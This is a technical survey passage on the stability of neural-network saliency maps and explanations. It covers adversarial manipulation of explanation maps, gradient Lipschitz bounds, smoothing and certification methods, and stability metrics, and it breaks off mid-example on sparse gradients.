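Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* how easily an attacker can exploit unstable gradients. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for small changes that would alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. In one setting, each pixel value could change by at most 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. They changed each image in 300 small steps, each in a direction that made the new map less like the old one, and kept the best version that still had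 the original class.

One version of the attack reduced the importance of the top pixels, a second shifted the map's centre of mass, and a third moved importance into a chosen area. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck. Random noise was far less effective than the deliberate attacks, but when it raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average.

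High dimension is part of the explanation. Changing each of d inputs by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of ε√d, and the gradient can change by up to K times that distance. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so changing each by only 0.01 moves the image a distance of 3.9. Consistent with this, the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the effect of dimension with a single unit, g(wᵀx), but this example does not quite work. Its gradient is w multiplied by one number, so a change in x scales all the entries equally. The attacks target maps whose entries are normalised to sum to 1, which removes this scaling and leaves a single unit's map unchanged. An attack needs at least two units with different weights, as in the example network.

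They also point out that each map is correct for its own input. The gradient differs between the two images, so the fragility is a property of the network, not an error in the method that produces the map. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the class score fastest, and they describe the two as orthogonal. This is consistent with the two kinds of stability being independent. *SAFARI* nevertheless reports a strong correlation between robust classification and robust explanations. Both findings can hold because a training method can improve both properties even if they fail in different directions.

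A later attack gave the attacker control over the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose a target map h* and minimised

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

over the altered image x′, where h(x′) is its explanation map and γ sets how strongly to keep the outputs unchanged. In one example, a picture of a dog received the map of a picture of a cat. In another, the map displayed a sentence stating that someone had manipulated the explanation. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

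Because the Hessian is zero, a gradient-based search has no direction to follow, so both groups searched on a copy of the network that replaced every ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. The images they found also worked on the original ReLU network.

### The example network with softplus

Softplus with sharpness β is

softplus(t) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βt)).

The slope of softplus with parameter β is s(βt), where s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The second derivative of softplus is β·s(βt)·(1 − s(βt)), which is largest at t = 0, where it equals β/4. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU.

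With softplus in place of ReLU, the example network's Hessian is diagonal because each hidden unit depends on a single feature. The chain rule multiplies softplus's second derivative by the square of the unit's weight, so the two diagonal entries are at most 9β/4 and 16β/4. The gradient's Lipschitz constant is the larger bound, 4β, which the Hessian's norm equals wherever x₂ = 0.

A small β gives a more stable gradient but a worse approximation of ReLU. Softplus exceeds ReLU by at most (ln 2)/β, and the example network has two units:

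| β | Gradient constant | Largest difference from the ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.014 |

Moving from (0.01, −0.01) to (−0.01, 0.01) rotates the ReLU network's gradient by 90 degrees. With softplus at β = 1, the same move changes the gradient only from (1.52, 1.96) to (1.48, 2.04).

### A bound from the weights

For deeper networks, a recursion over the layers gives an upper bound on the gradient constant. Let J_ℓ be the Jacobian of layer ℓ's output with respect to the network's input. Let A_ℓ and B_ℓ be upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of that output and of J_ℓ, both as functions of the network's input. Let c₁ and c₂ be the largest absolute values of the nonlinearity's first and second derivatives.

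By the chain rule, J_ℓ = D_ℓ W_ℓ J_(ℓ−1), where D_ℓ is the diagonal matrix of the nonlinearity's slopes. When the input moves, J_(ℓ−1) and D_ℓ both change.

- Per unit of distance, J_(ℓ−1) changes by at most B_(ℓ−1). Multiplying by W_ℓ and D_ℓ turns this into at most c₁‖W_ℓ‖B_(ℓ−1).
- Per unit of distance, D_ℓ changes by at most c₂‖W_ℓ‖A_(ℓ−1). It multiplies W_ℓ J_(ℓ−1), which has norm at most ‖W_ℓ‖A_(ℓ−1), so the contribution is at most c₂‖W_ℓ‖²A_(ℓ−1)².

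Here ‖W_ℓ‖ is the spectral norm. Together, these give

A_ℓ ≤ c₁‖W_ℓ‖A_(ℓ−1) and B_ℓ ≤ c₁‖W_ℓ‖B_(ℓ−1) + c₂‖W_ℓ‖²A_(ℓ−1)²,

starting from A₀ = 1 and B₀ = 0. The inequality for A is the product bound on the output constant.

For the softplus version of the example network, c₁ = 1, c₂ = β/4 and ‖W₁‖ = 4, so B₁ = (β/4) × 16 = 4β. The output layer has no nonlinearity, so it only multiplies this by ‖W₂‖ = √2, which gives a bound of 4√2β, about 5.66β. This is larger than the true constant, 4β, for the same reason that the product bound is too large.

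*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) proves the same bound, written as a sum over layers, with Frobenius norms in place of spectral norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, and here it raises the bound to 8.84β.

The gradient bound can grow much faster with depth than the output bound because it contains squared spectral norms. With ten hidden softplus layers of spectral norm 2 and β = 1, the output bound is 1,024 and the gradient bound is about 524,000. If every spectral norm is 1, the gradient bound is 2.5. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also bounds, layer by layer, how much a convolutional network's gradient can change within a ball.

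An earlier attempt at such a bound is wrong. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues propose that the gradient constant is at most the product, over all layers, of ‖W_ℓ‖² and the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearity's slope. Their derivation relies on the claim, in a footnote, that the Lipschitz constant of a product of two functions is the product of their Lipschitz constants. This fails for x times x on the interval from 0 to 10, where each factor has constant 1 but x² has slope 20 at x = 10. A correct upper bound multiplies each function's largest absolute value by the other's Lipschitz constant and adds the two results, which here gives 10 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 20.

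The error matters in practice because an output layer without a nonlinearity has a constant slope, which makes its factor, and therefore the whole proposed product, zero. For the softplus version of the example network, the formula gives 0 instead of 4β. Ghorbani and colleagues call their calculation suggestive because Lipschitz bounds are rarely tight, but the more serious problem is that the formula does not give an upper bound. Their practical advice to penalise the spectral norms of the weights still holds, because the correct recursion also depends on those norms.

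### Training for low curvature

The bound suggests that shrinking the weights or using a smoother nonlinearity would make gradients more stable. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) test both, using weight decay to shrink the weights and softplus as the smoother nonlinearity. They also penalize the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian H at each training input. Computing all of H would take one backward pass per input feature, so they draw a random vector v and compute only Hv. The expected squared length of Hv equals the squared Frobenius norm of H, and a single random vector estimated the norm with a relative error of about 6%.

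They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The last column is the average correlation between the saliency maps before and after adding the noise:

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus with β = 10, weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 |
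| The same with a weak Hessian penalty | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| The same with a penalty 100 times stronger | 86.5% | 0.88 |
| The same with a penalty 10,000 times stronger | 82.7% | 0.90 |

*SAFARI* cites a rule of thumb that two maps are inconsistent if their correlation is below 0.4 and consistent if it is above 0.6. By this standard, the weak penalty was enough to make the maps consistent, and it lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Much stronger penalties lowered accuracy by several points and brought little further benefit.

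The Hessian penalty greatly reduced the Hessian norm but barely changed the size of the weights. A bound computed from the weights alone would therefore not reflect most of the improvement. But the penalty applies only at the training inputs and guarantees nothing elsewhere.

A small β does not guarantee stability either. Softplus with β = 10 at t equals one tenth of softplus with β = 1 at 10t. The example network with β = 10 therefore computes the same function as a network with β = 1, first-layer weights of 30 and 40, and output weights of 0.1, and both have a gradient constant of 40. Dombrowski and colleagues note this equivalence, but found that networks trained with different values of β had weights of similar size, so larger weights did not offset a smaller β.

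For ReLU networks, the weight norms and the number of kinks that a path crosses together bound the change in the gradient along a path of constant output. This is a reason to expect weight decay to help ReLU networks too. But it is not a Lipschitz bound, because even an arbitrarily short path may cross a kink.

Like the output constant, the gradient constant depends on the scale of the output. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, avoid this with normalised curvature,

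C(x) = ‖H(x)‖₂ / (‖∇f(x)‖₂ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a small step δ, the gradient changes by roughly C(x)‖δ‖ relative to its own length. In the softplus version of the example network, C is 1.6β at the origin. One drawback is that C can be large where the gradient is almost zero, and a big relative change there may matter little to a reader.

They build low-curvature networks from layers with limited Lipschitz constants and a centred softplus, which subtracts (ln 2)/β so that the function is zero at zero. Without this correction, softplus grows without limit as β approaches 0, whereas the centred version approaches the straight line t/2. Each layer learns its own β, and training penalises large values. They tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The norms below are for the gradient and Hessian of the training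 loss, not of a class score:

| Network | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Low-curvature with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

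The low-curvature network had a slightly larger gradient than the standard one but a Hessian norm about five times smaller, so in trained networks, too, the gradient can be more stable without being smaller. Without an additional penalty on the size of the gradient, the new architecture did no better than the simpler combination of softplus and weight decay from Dombrowski and colleagues. With the penalty, it did better, and random noise changed its gradient about ten times less than in a standard network, with almost no loss of accuracy.

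Srinivas and colleagues also found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature was almost the same on both. A likely reason for the smaller training norms is that the loss is nearly flat on images the network has already fitted well. Hessian norms of the loss on the training set can therefore make a network's gradients look much more stable than they are.

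These training experiments used random noise, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attack. They also measured how similar the maps were, not whether people understood the networks better.

Widening the gaps between gradient entries can protect a ranking of features, as can lowering the curvature. If two entries differ by g, moving the input a distance r changes their difference by at most √2·K·r, so their order cannot change within a distance of g/(√2·K). In the softplus version of the example network with β = 1, the gradient at (2, 1) is (2.99, 3.93). The gap is 0.94 and K is 4, so x₂ remains the more important feature for any step shorter than about 0.17. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains networks to widen such gaps directly instead of lowering the curvature.

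### Smoothing the gradient after training

Smoothing can also stabilise a network's saliency maps without retraining. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) use the ReLU network for predictions but replace ReLU with softplus to compute explanations. With β around 1, this largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network. Attackers who target the smoothed maps directly can still change them, but much less than unsmoothed ones.

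The two methods are closely related. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, but its average over random noise is the probability that the noisy input is positive, which rises smoothly as the input increases. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single unit and noise with a particular bell-shaped distribution, this average is exactly the slope of softplus. They do not prove this for deeper networks, but observe that the maps look alike.

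With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, SmoothGrad gives the example network the map

(3Φ(x₁/σ), 4Φ(x₂/σ)),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. The Lipschitz constant of this map is about 1.6/σ. More generally, if a network has output constant L, averaging over Gaussian noise gives a map with constant at most L/σ. Output stability alone puts no limit on how fast the gradient changes, but together with smoothing it does.

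The drawback is that the map now describes the network's average over a neighbourhood. At (−1, −1), the example network's gradient is (0, 0), but the smoothed map with σ = 1 is (0.48, 0.63). The smoothed values are wrong for very small steps, but they show that both features can matter nearby.

### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, replace averaging with optimisation. For a chosen ρ > 0, the Moreau envelope of f is

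f^ρ(x) = min over z of f(z) + ‖z − x‖₂²/(2ρ).

The envelope at x is the minimum, over points z, of the output at z plus a penalty on the distance from x to z. MoreauGrad is the gradient of the envelope and equals (x − z*)/ρ, where z* is the z that attains the minimum.

For the example network, the first entry of the map is 0 when x₁ is negative, x₁/ρ when x₁ is between 0 and 3ρ, and 3 beyond that. The second entry follows the same pattern but levels off at 4. Each jump has become a ramp with slope 1/ρ, so the map's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/ρ. At (−1, −1) the map is still (0, 0), unlike SmoothGrad's map.

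The example is easy because its function is convex. In general, the theorem requires weak convexity, which means that adding (λ/2)‖x‖₂² makes the function convex for some λ. If ρ is below 1/λ, the map has a constant of at most

1 / min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ).

Many ReLU networks are not weakly convex for any λ. For example, −ReLU(x) has a downward kink that no multiple of x² can remove. Zhang and Farnia therefore suggest first smoothing the network with Gaussian noise, which makes it weakly convex with λ = L/σ. Even with the best choice of ρ, the combination guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 2L/σ, twice the L/σ guaranteed by Gaussian smoothing alone. These bounds therefore give no reason to expect more stable maps from the combination than from SmoothGrad.

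The experimental results are more favourable. Zhang and Farnia attacked the maps of several methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet. They compared the maps before and after the attacks by Euclidean distance, overlap of the most important pixels and visual similarity. MoreauGrad outperformed the other methods, and its maps differed from the plain gradient about as much as SmoothGrad's did. Zhang and Farnia set ρ to 1 by a rule of thumb, not from an estimate of λ, so the theorem's condition may not have held in these tests.

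### Stability to the training data and the loss of fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, use "stability" to describe how much the saliency map of a fixed input changes when the network is trained on different data. In their formal definition, the two training sets differ in a single example. This is closer to the consistency across retrained networks that Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues measured than to gradient stability.

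Ye and Farnia state that their property does not imply robustness to changes in the input. Nor does robustness to changes in the input imply their property. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so the Lipschitz constant of its gradient is 0, but its coefficients can differ greatly between training sets.

They prove a smaller bound on this instability for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient, and the bound shrinks as σ grows. To test the effect, they trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet and compared their maps of the same images. Smoothing raised the average structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps, from 0.16 to 0.23. It also increased the overlap of the 500 most important pixels, but only from 6% to 12%.

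Smoothing also moves the map away from the network's actual gradient, which Ye and Farnia call a loss of fidelity. Their bound on this loss is proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input features, because Gaussian noise typically moves the input by σ√m and the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. In place of K, they use the bound from the layer recursion with c₁ = c₂ = 1. The result guarantees little distortion when the gradient is already stable, which is when smoothing is least needed.

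For ReLU networks, no bound of this form can hold at every input. Just to the right of the kink at x₁ = 0, the first entry of the example network's gradient is 3, but its smoothed value is about 1.5 no matter how small σ is. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average distance between smoothed and unsmoothed maps grew steadily with σ.

How much smoothing to use depends on the purpose of the saliency map. Ye and Farnia recommend prioritising fidelity when debugging a misclassification, because the aim is to find out what that network did with that input. They recommend prioritising stability when researchers use saliency maps to learn about the world, for example to find which parts of a medical image are related to a disease. A pattern that disappears when the network is retrained on similar data is unlikely to reflect the disease.

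## Stability defined on the explanation instead of the network

Explanation stability depends on both the network and the method used to explain it, whereas output stability and gradient stability depend only on the network. It is a property of the explanation map e, which takes an input x to an explanation of the network's prediction at x, usually one score per feature. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation, whatever its form, is valid around an input only if it stays roughly constant nearby.

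### The local estimate

The definition asks that every input x have some radius δ > 0 and some constant L for which

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ whenever ‖x − x′‖ < δ.

Both δ and L can differ between inputs, since there is no reason to expect very different inputs to have similar explanations. To compare methods, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola fix a radius ε and estimate

L̂(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂.

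Their printed formula has "argmax", which would return the input x′, but they clearly mean the largest ratio. They give no ideal value for L̂ and use it only to compare methods.

Tiny changes to the input make no sense for categorical data, such as criminal records. The finite-sample version therefore takes the maximum only over test examples within ε of x. It is trivial to compute but weaker, because it leaves out every input not in the test set.

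If the explanation in the example network is the plain gradient and ε = 0.1, then L̂ is 0 at (2, 1), because the gradient is the same throughout the ball. At (0.05, 1), the gradient changes by 3 once x₁ crosses zero, which is 0.05 away, so L̂ is 3/0.05 = 60.

Gradient × input, a different explanation method that multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its feature, can remove this instability. For the example network, it gives (ReLU(3x₁), ReLU(4x₂)), which has Lipschitz constant 4 and so never jumps. The jumps disappear because each hidden unit uses a single feature. For the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂), gradient × input still jumps from (0, 0) to about (5, −5) as the input crosses the boundary at (5, −5).

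### LIME, SHAP and gradient methods

LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, need only the network's outputs. LIME generates random variants of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to these pairs. The model is usually linear, and its coefficients are the explanation. SHAP scores a feature by how much the output changes when the feature is added to a subset of the others, averaged over all subsets.

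*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* compares LIME and SHAP with five other methods, most of them based on gradients. None was stable, and the methods that perturb the input were generally less stable than the gradient-based ones. LIME did especially badly on handwritten digits. In one gradient-based example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a bullmastiff produced a very different saliency map, although the predicted probability only moved from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

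These estimates are lower bounds, because a search for the worst x′ can miss it. The search used 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow to run. The shorter search should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable, so it does not explain their poor results.

Random sampling probably explains some of them. If two runs of LIME on the same input give different scores, the ratio in L̂ can grow without limit as x′ approaches x. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure this variation on its own in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They ran each method 50 times per input and found the largest k for which the score distributions of the top k features were clearly separate. For a random forest, SHAP's k was higher than LIME's on every test input in two of four datasets. A method that varies little between runs can still be unstable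 across inputs. The plain gradient, for example, gives the same result every time but can jump between neighbouring inputs.

### Self-explaining networks

Stability can also be part of the network's design. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute

f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + ⋯ + θ_k(x)h_k(x),

where h(x) is a short list of concepts and θ(x) holds their coefficients. The explanation is the list of concepts with their coefficients. Near any input x₀, the coefficients must vary slowly relative to the concepts:

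‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

A change to the pixels that leaves every concept the same must therefore leave the coefficients the same. If h has Lipschitz constant M, then θ has a local Lipschitz constant of at most LM with respect to the input.

This condition is hard to impose directly, so training adds a penalty,

λ‖∇f(x) − J_h(x)ᵀθ(x)‖,

where J_h is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. If the coefficients were constant, the two terms would be equal. By the product rule, their difference is J_θ(x)ᵀh(x), the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the coefficients.

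A penalty of zero does not guarantee stable coefficients. Any ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x wherever the gradient exists, so it has the required form, with the raw features as concepts and the gradient as coefficients. In the example network at (2, 1), this gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient exists, but the coefficients jump at the boundaries between linear regions.

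The concepts can be the raw features, or they can be learned. To learn them, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train h so that a second network can reconstruct the input from a few active concepts. They then describe each concept by the training examples that activate it most. In a digit classifier, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

Accuracy on digits fell only from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On two tabular datasets, greater stability came with some loss of accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy as well. As measured by the estimate L̂, which divides by the distance between concepts, self-explaining networks were much more stable than LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods.

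Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, apply a similar idea to the choice of features. One network opens or closes a gate for each feature of each input, and a second network predicts from the features that get through. Training penalises

λ₁‖z(x)‖₀ + λ₂ Σ K(x, x′)‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²,

where z(x) is the list of gates, the sum runs over other inputs x′, and K is large for similar inputs. The penalty favours few features per input and similar features for similar inputs.

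### From a stable network to a stable explanation

When the explanation is the plain gradient, explanation stability and gradient stability are the same condition. A saliency map of absolute values is at least as stable as the gradient, because taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart. A small Lipschitz constant for the network's output does not guarantee that either explanation is stable.

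If a network f has Lipschitz constant L, explanations from methods that remove features and compare outputs are also stable. The simplest of these methods scores feature i by f(x) minus the output with feature i set to zero. Moving the input a distance r changes each of these two outputs by at most Lr, so the score changes by at most 2Lr. With d features, the vector of scores changes by at most 2√d·Lr. SHAP averages differences of the same kind, so the bound also holds for SHAP if removing a feature means setting it to zero. RISE averages the outputs over random masks that keep the feature, without subtracting anything, so its bound is √d·Lr.

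For the function sin(1000x)/1000, whose gradient can reverse over a tiny distance, the removal score f(x) − f(0) never changes faster than x does.

These bounds can be loose. The example network has L = 5 and d = 2, so the bound on SHAP's Lipschitz constant is about 14.1, but the network's SHAP scores are (ReLU(3x₁), ReLU(4x₂)), whose true constant is 4. For a colour image with 150,528 inputs, the bound is about 776 times L.

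Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove these bounds and extend some of them to networks that are only usually smooth. A network is probabilistically Lipschitz if

P(|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α

for random inputs x and x′ from the data. The matching property of an explanation method is its astuteness,

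P(‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r).

For methods that remove one feature at a time, the theorem guarantees astuteness of at least 1 − α when λ = 2√d·L. For SHAP, the lower bound is 1 − β, where β is at least α and approaches α under an assumption about inputs with removed features. The proof for RISE covers only the case α = 0.

Removing features can make explanations unstable even when the network is perfectly smooth on the data. If no real example has a feature equal to zero, the network's output could still jump when that feature is set to zero, and its explanations would jump too. Khan and colleagues make no extra assumption for methods that remove one feature, but the same problem seems to arise for those methods.

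In the experiments, limiting the Lipschitz constant of a four-layer network raised the astuteness of all three kinds of method at a given λ. Part of this increase may be an effect of scale, since dividing a network's output by 100 also divides the methods' scores by 100, which raises astuteness without changing which features matter. Across seven datasets and four types of classifier, measured astuteness was always above the predicted minimum, often by a wide margin.

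LIME for tabular data is an exception, because it can sort feature values into bins first. Two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can then receive very different explanations, no matter how close they are or how smooth the network is.

### Certified explanations

The estimate L̂ can miss the worst nearby input, whereas a certificate covers all of them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels for any explanation method that scores them:

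1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image, many times over.
2. Explain each noisy copy, and label the top K% of its pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Give a pixel whichever label it receives with probability above a threshold τ, or no label if neither does.

Every label then stays the same for any change to the image with length less than R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.10. Because the probabilities are estimated from 100 noisy copies, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. It applies to the smoothed labels, not to the original map. It also covers only very small changes, since a distance of 0.10 spread evenly over 150,528 inputs is about 0.00026 per input.

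Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. They could certify almost no pixels for the plain gradient with respect to the input. RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules.

### Are stable explanations better?

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. A method that gives every input the same scores is a counterexample. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, its astuteness is 1 and every pixel can be certified, but its scores contain no information about the network.

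Something close to this happened in tests by Anani and colleagues. When they took gradients at the network's final layer, one classifier produced almost the same grid pattern for every image, and these maps were among the easiest to certify. But when the researchers combined four photographs into one image, the maps located the photograph of the right class no better than chance. Taking gradients at the pixels instead produced almost no certified pixels, but the few there were localised well.

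Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, report the same problem with their own metric, the Explanation Reliability Index. The index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation under small changes to the input, the model or the data. A constant explanation scored a perfect 1 for stability over time, but the features it selected had no predictive value (R² of about zero). Gradient × input scored only 0.21, but its features reached an R² of 0.87. MCIR, a method that Sengupta and colleagues favour, has zero drift by construction, so its perfect scores are not evidence of quality either.

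The paper also proves a lower bound on the index from the network's Lipschitz constant. However, the proof assumes that the explanation depends only on the network's output, which is not true of most methods. In the example network, the inputs (2, 1) and (−1, 2.5) both have output 10, but their gradients are (3, 4) and (0, 4).

A more basic conflict arises when the network itself changes sharply. In the example network, the gradient is (0, 4) at (−0.01, 1) and (3, 4) at (0.01, 1). An explanation map with Lipschitz constant 10 can differ by at most 0.2 between these inputs, so its errors at the two must add up to at least 2.8, and at least one of them must be 1.4 or more. A smaller constant raises these minimum errors.

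This argument assumes that a faithful explanation should match the gradient at a single point. If it should instead describe the network's behaviour over a neighbourhood, an average of the two gradients may be more faithful than either. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* ties how stable an explanation should be to its purpose, much as Ye and Farnia do for smoothing. It adds that an explanation meant for learning about the world may need to be more stable than the model itself.

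### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, reply that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies. They take the percentage change in each score, compute the norm of these changes and divide it by one of three quantities:

- relative input stability: the percentage change in the input
- relative representation stability: the percentage change in the hidden units
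- relative output stability: the change in the output before its conversion to a class

Each measure is the largest such ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, so higher values mean less stability. Unlike L̂, percentages also allow comparisons between methods whose scores have different scales.

Moving from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) in the example network changes the gradient from (3, 4) to (0, 4), the hidden units from (0.03, 4) to (0, 4) and the output from 4.03 to 4. For this pair, the ratios are:

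| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Original ratio, as in L̂ | 150 |
| Relative input stability | 0.5 |
| Relative representation stability | 1 |
| Relative output stability | 33 |

The representation measure is low because a hidden unit switched off, which justifies a change in the explanation. The output measure is high because the prediction barely changed. The right measure depends on whether "behaviour" means the network's internal computation or its predictions.

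Relative measures have their own problems. When the first score is 0, its percentage change is undefined, so explanations with many zeros need special treatment. A constant explanation with no zeros still gets a perfect score on all three measures.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random baseline on three datasets about credit, bail and income. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures.

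### Reporting stability together with faithfulness

A constant explanation can pass any of these stability tests, so a stability score should be reported with a faithfulness score. Khan and colleagues report both scores for LIME and SHAP on four benchmark datasets, using astuteness as the stability score. They measure faithfulness by how much the prediction changes when the highest-scoring features change. For neural networks, LIME had the higher astuteness on all four datasets, but SHAP was more faithful on two of them. LIME was more faithful on one, and the two methods tied on the other.

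Faithfulness measures can be misleading too. Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels that each map marked as important and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. It fell steeply even for the uninformative grid patterns, probably because deleting a grid of pixels damages any image. The localisation test revealed the problem, which is a good reason to report more than one measure.

The result can also depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tests MeTFA, which smooths explanations using sampling and a statistical test. Smoothing slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures but greatly raised it on new, robust ones. The robust measures are likely to favour explanations designed for robustness, which weakens the support for smoothing.

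### A user study

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, tested whether explanations with better scores help people. Their main method samples points around each training input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs at those points and penalises the error of the fit. This trains the network for fidelity, meaning a linear explanation predicts the network's outputs near the input. On a housing dataset, the penalty reduced the error of LIME's explanations from 0.14 to 0.057 and their average squared change between nearby inputs from 0.0047 to 0.0012. The network's accuracy stayed about the same.

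Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people and asked them to raise a predicted house price to a target range by changing one feature at a time. After each step, participants saw a new explanation with the feature names hidden. Each person did five rounds with an ordinary network and a regularised one side by side. The researchers excluded six people who took an extreme number of steps in at least one round, probably by clicking at random.

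| | Ordinary | Regularised | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| More useful explanations (people) | 11 | 28 | 15 |
| Closer to expectations (people) | 11 | 26 | 17 |

The difference in steps was statistically significant (p = 0.001). A simple program that used only the explanations also needed fewer steps with the regularised network.

This is good evidence that the training helped people, but it does not show that stability was the reason. The penalty was designed to improve fidelity, and stability improved along with it. Fidelity also helps directly with the task, since people succeed by predicting what each change will do. Most people who preferred the regularised network mentioned how well the predicted changes matched the actual ones. In the examples that Plumb and colleagues show, that network's explanations also had fewer large coefficients, which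 may have made them easier to use.

A second penalty, which limits how much the output changes near each training input, is closer to a test of stability alone. On handwritten digits, it cut the average squared change in saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008 with no loss of accuracy. Some of that drop may come from smaller gradients rather than steadier ones. Plumb and colleagues did not test these maps on people.

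They also point out that a network with a large output constant can still be easy to explain, for example if it is a linear model with large coefficients.

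## Sparse explanations: input gradients with few large entries

A saliency map is easier to read if only a few features have large scores. When the map is the input gradient, the strict definition of sparsity limits its ℓ0 count,

‖∇f(x)‖₀ ≤ s,

either at one input or on average over a dataset. The example network, f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + ReLU(4x₂), satisfies this with s = 1 at (2, −1), where the gradient is (3, 0). At (2, 1) the gradient is (3, 4), so s must be 2.

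Trained networks rarely have gradient entries of exactly zero, so researchers count the entries above a threshold, take the ℓ1 norm, or apply the Hoyer and Gini measures to the gradient instead of the weights. The ℓ1 norm and the count above a fixed threshold both depend on the scale of the output, so shrinking the output makes every gradient look sparser by these two measures.

### Sparse layers with a dense gradient

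Sparse layers can produce a dense gradient because paths multiply with depth, and two layers are enough. Take a network with four inputs, four hidden ReLU units and four outputs, and let

W₁ = [[1, 1, 0, 0], [1, −1, 0, 0], [0, 0, 1, 1], [0, 0, 1, −1]],

W₂ = [[1, 0, 1, 0], [0, 1, 0, 1], [1, 0, −1, 0], [0, 1, 0, −1]].

Every row has two non-zero weights, so each layer uses 8 of its 16. At the input (2, 1, 2, 1), the hidden units receive 3, 1, 3 and 1. All four are active, and near this input the network multiplies its input by

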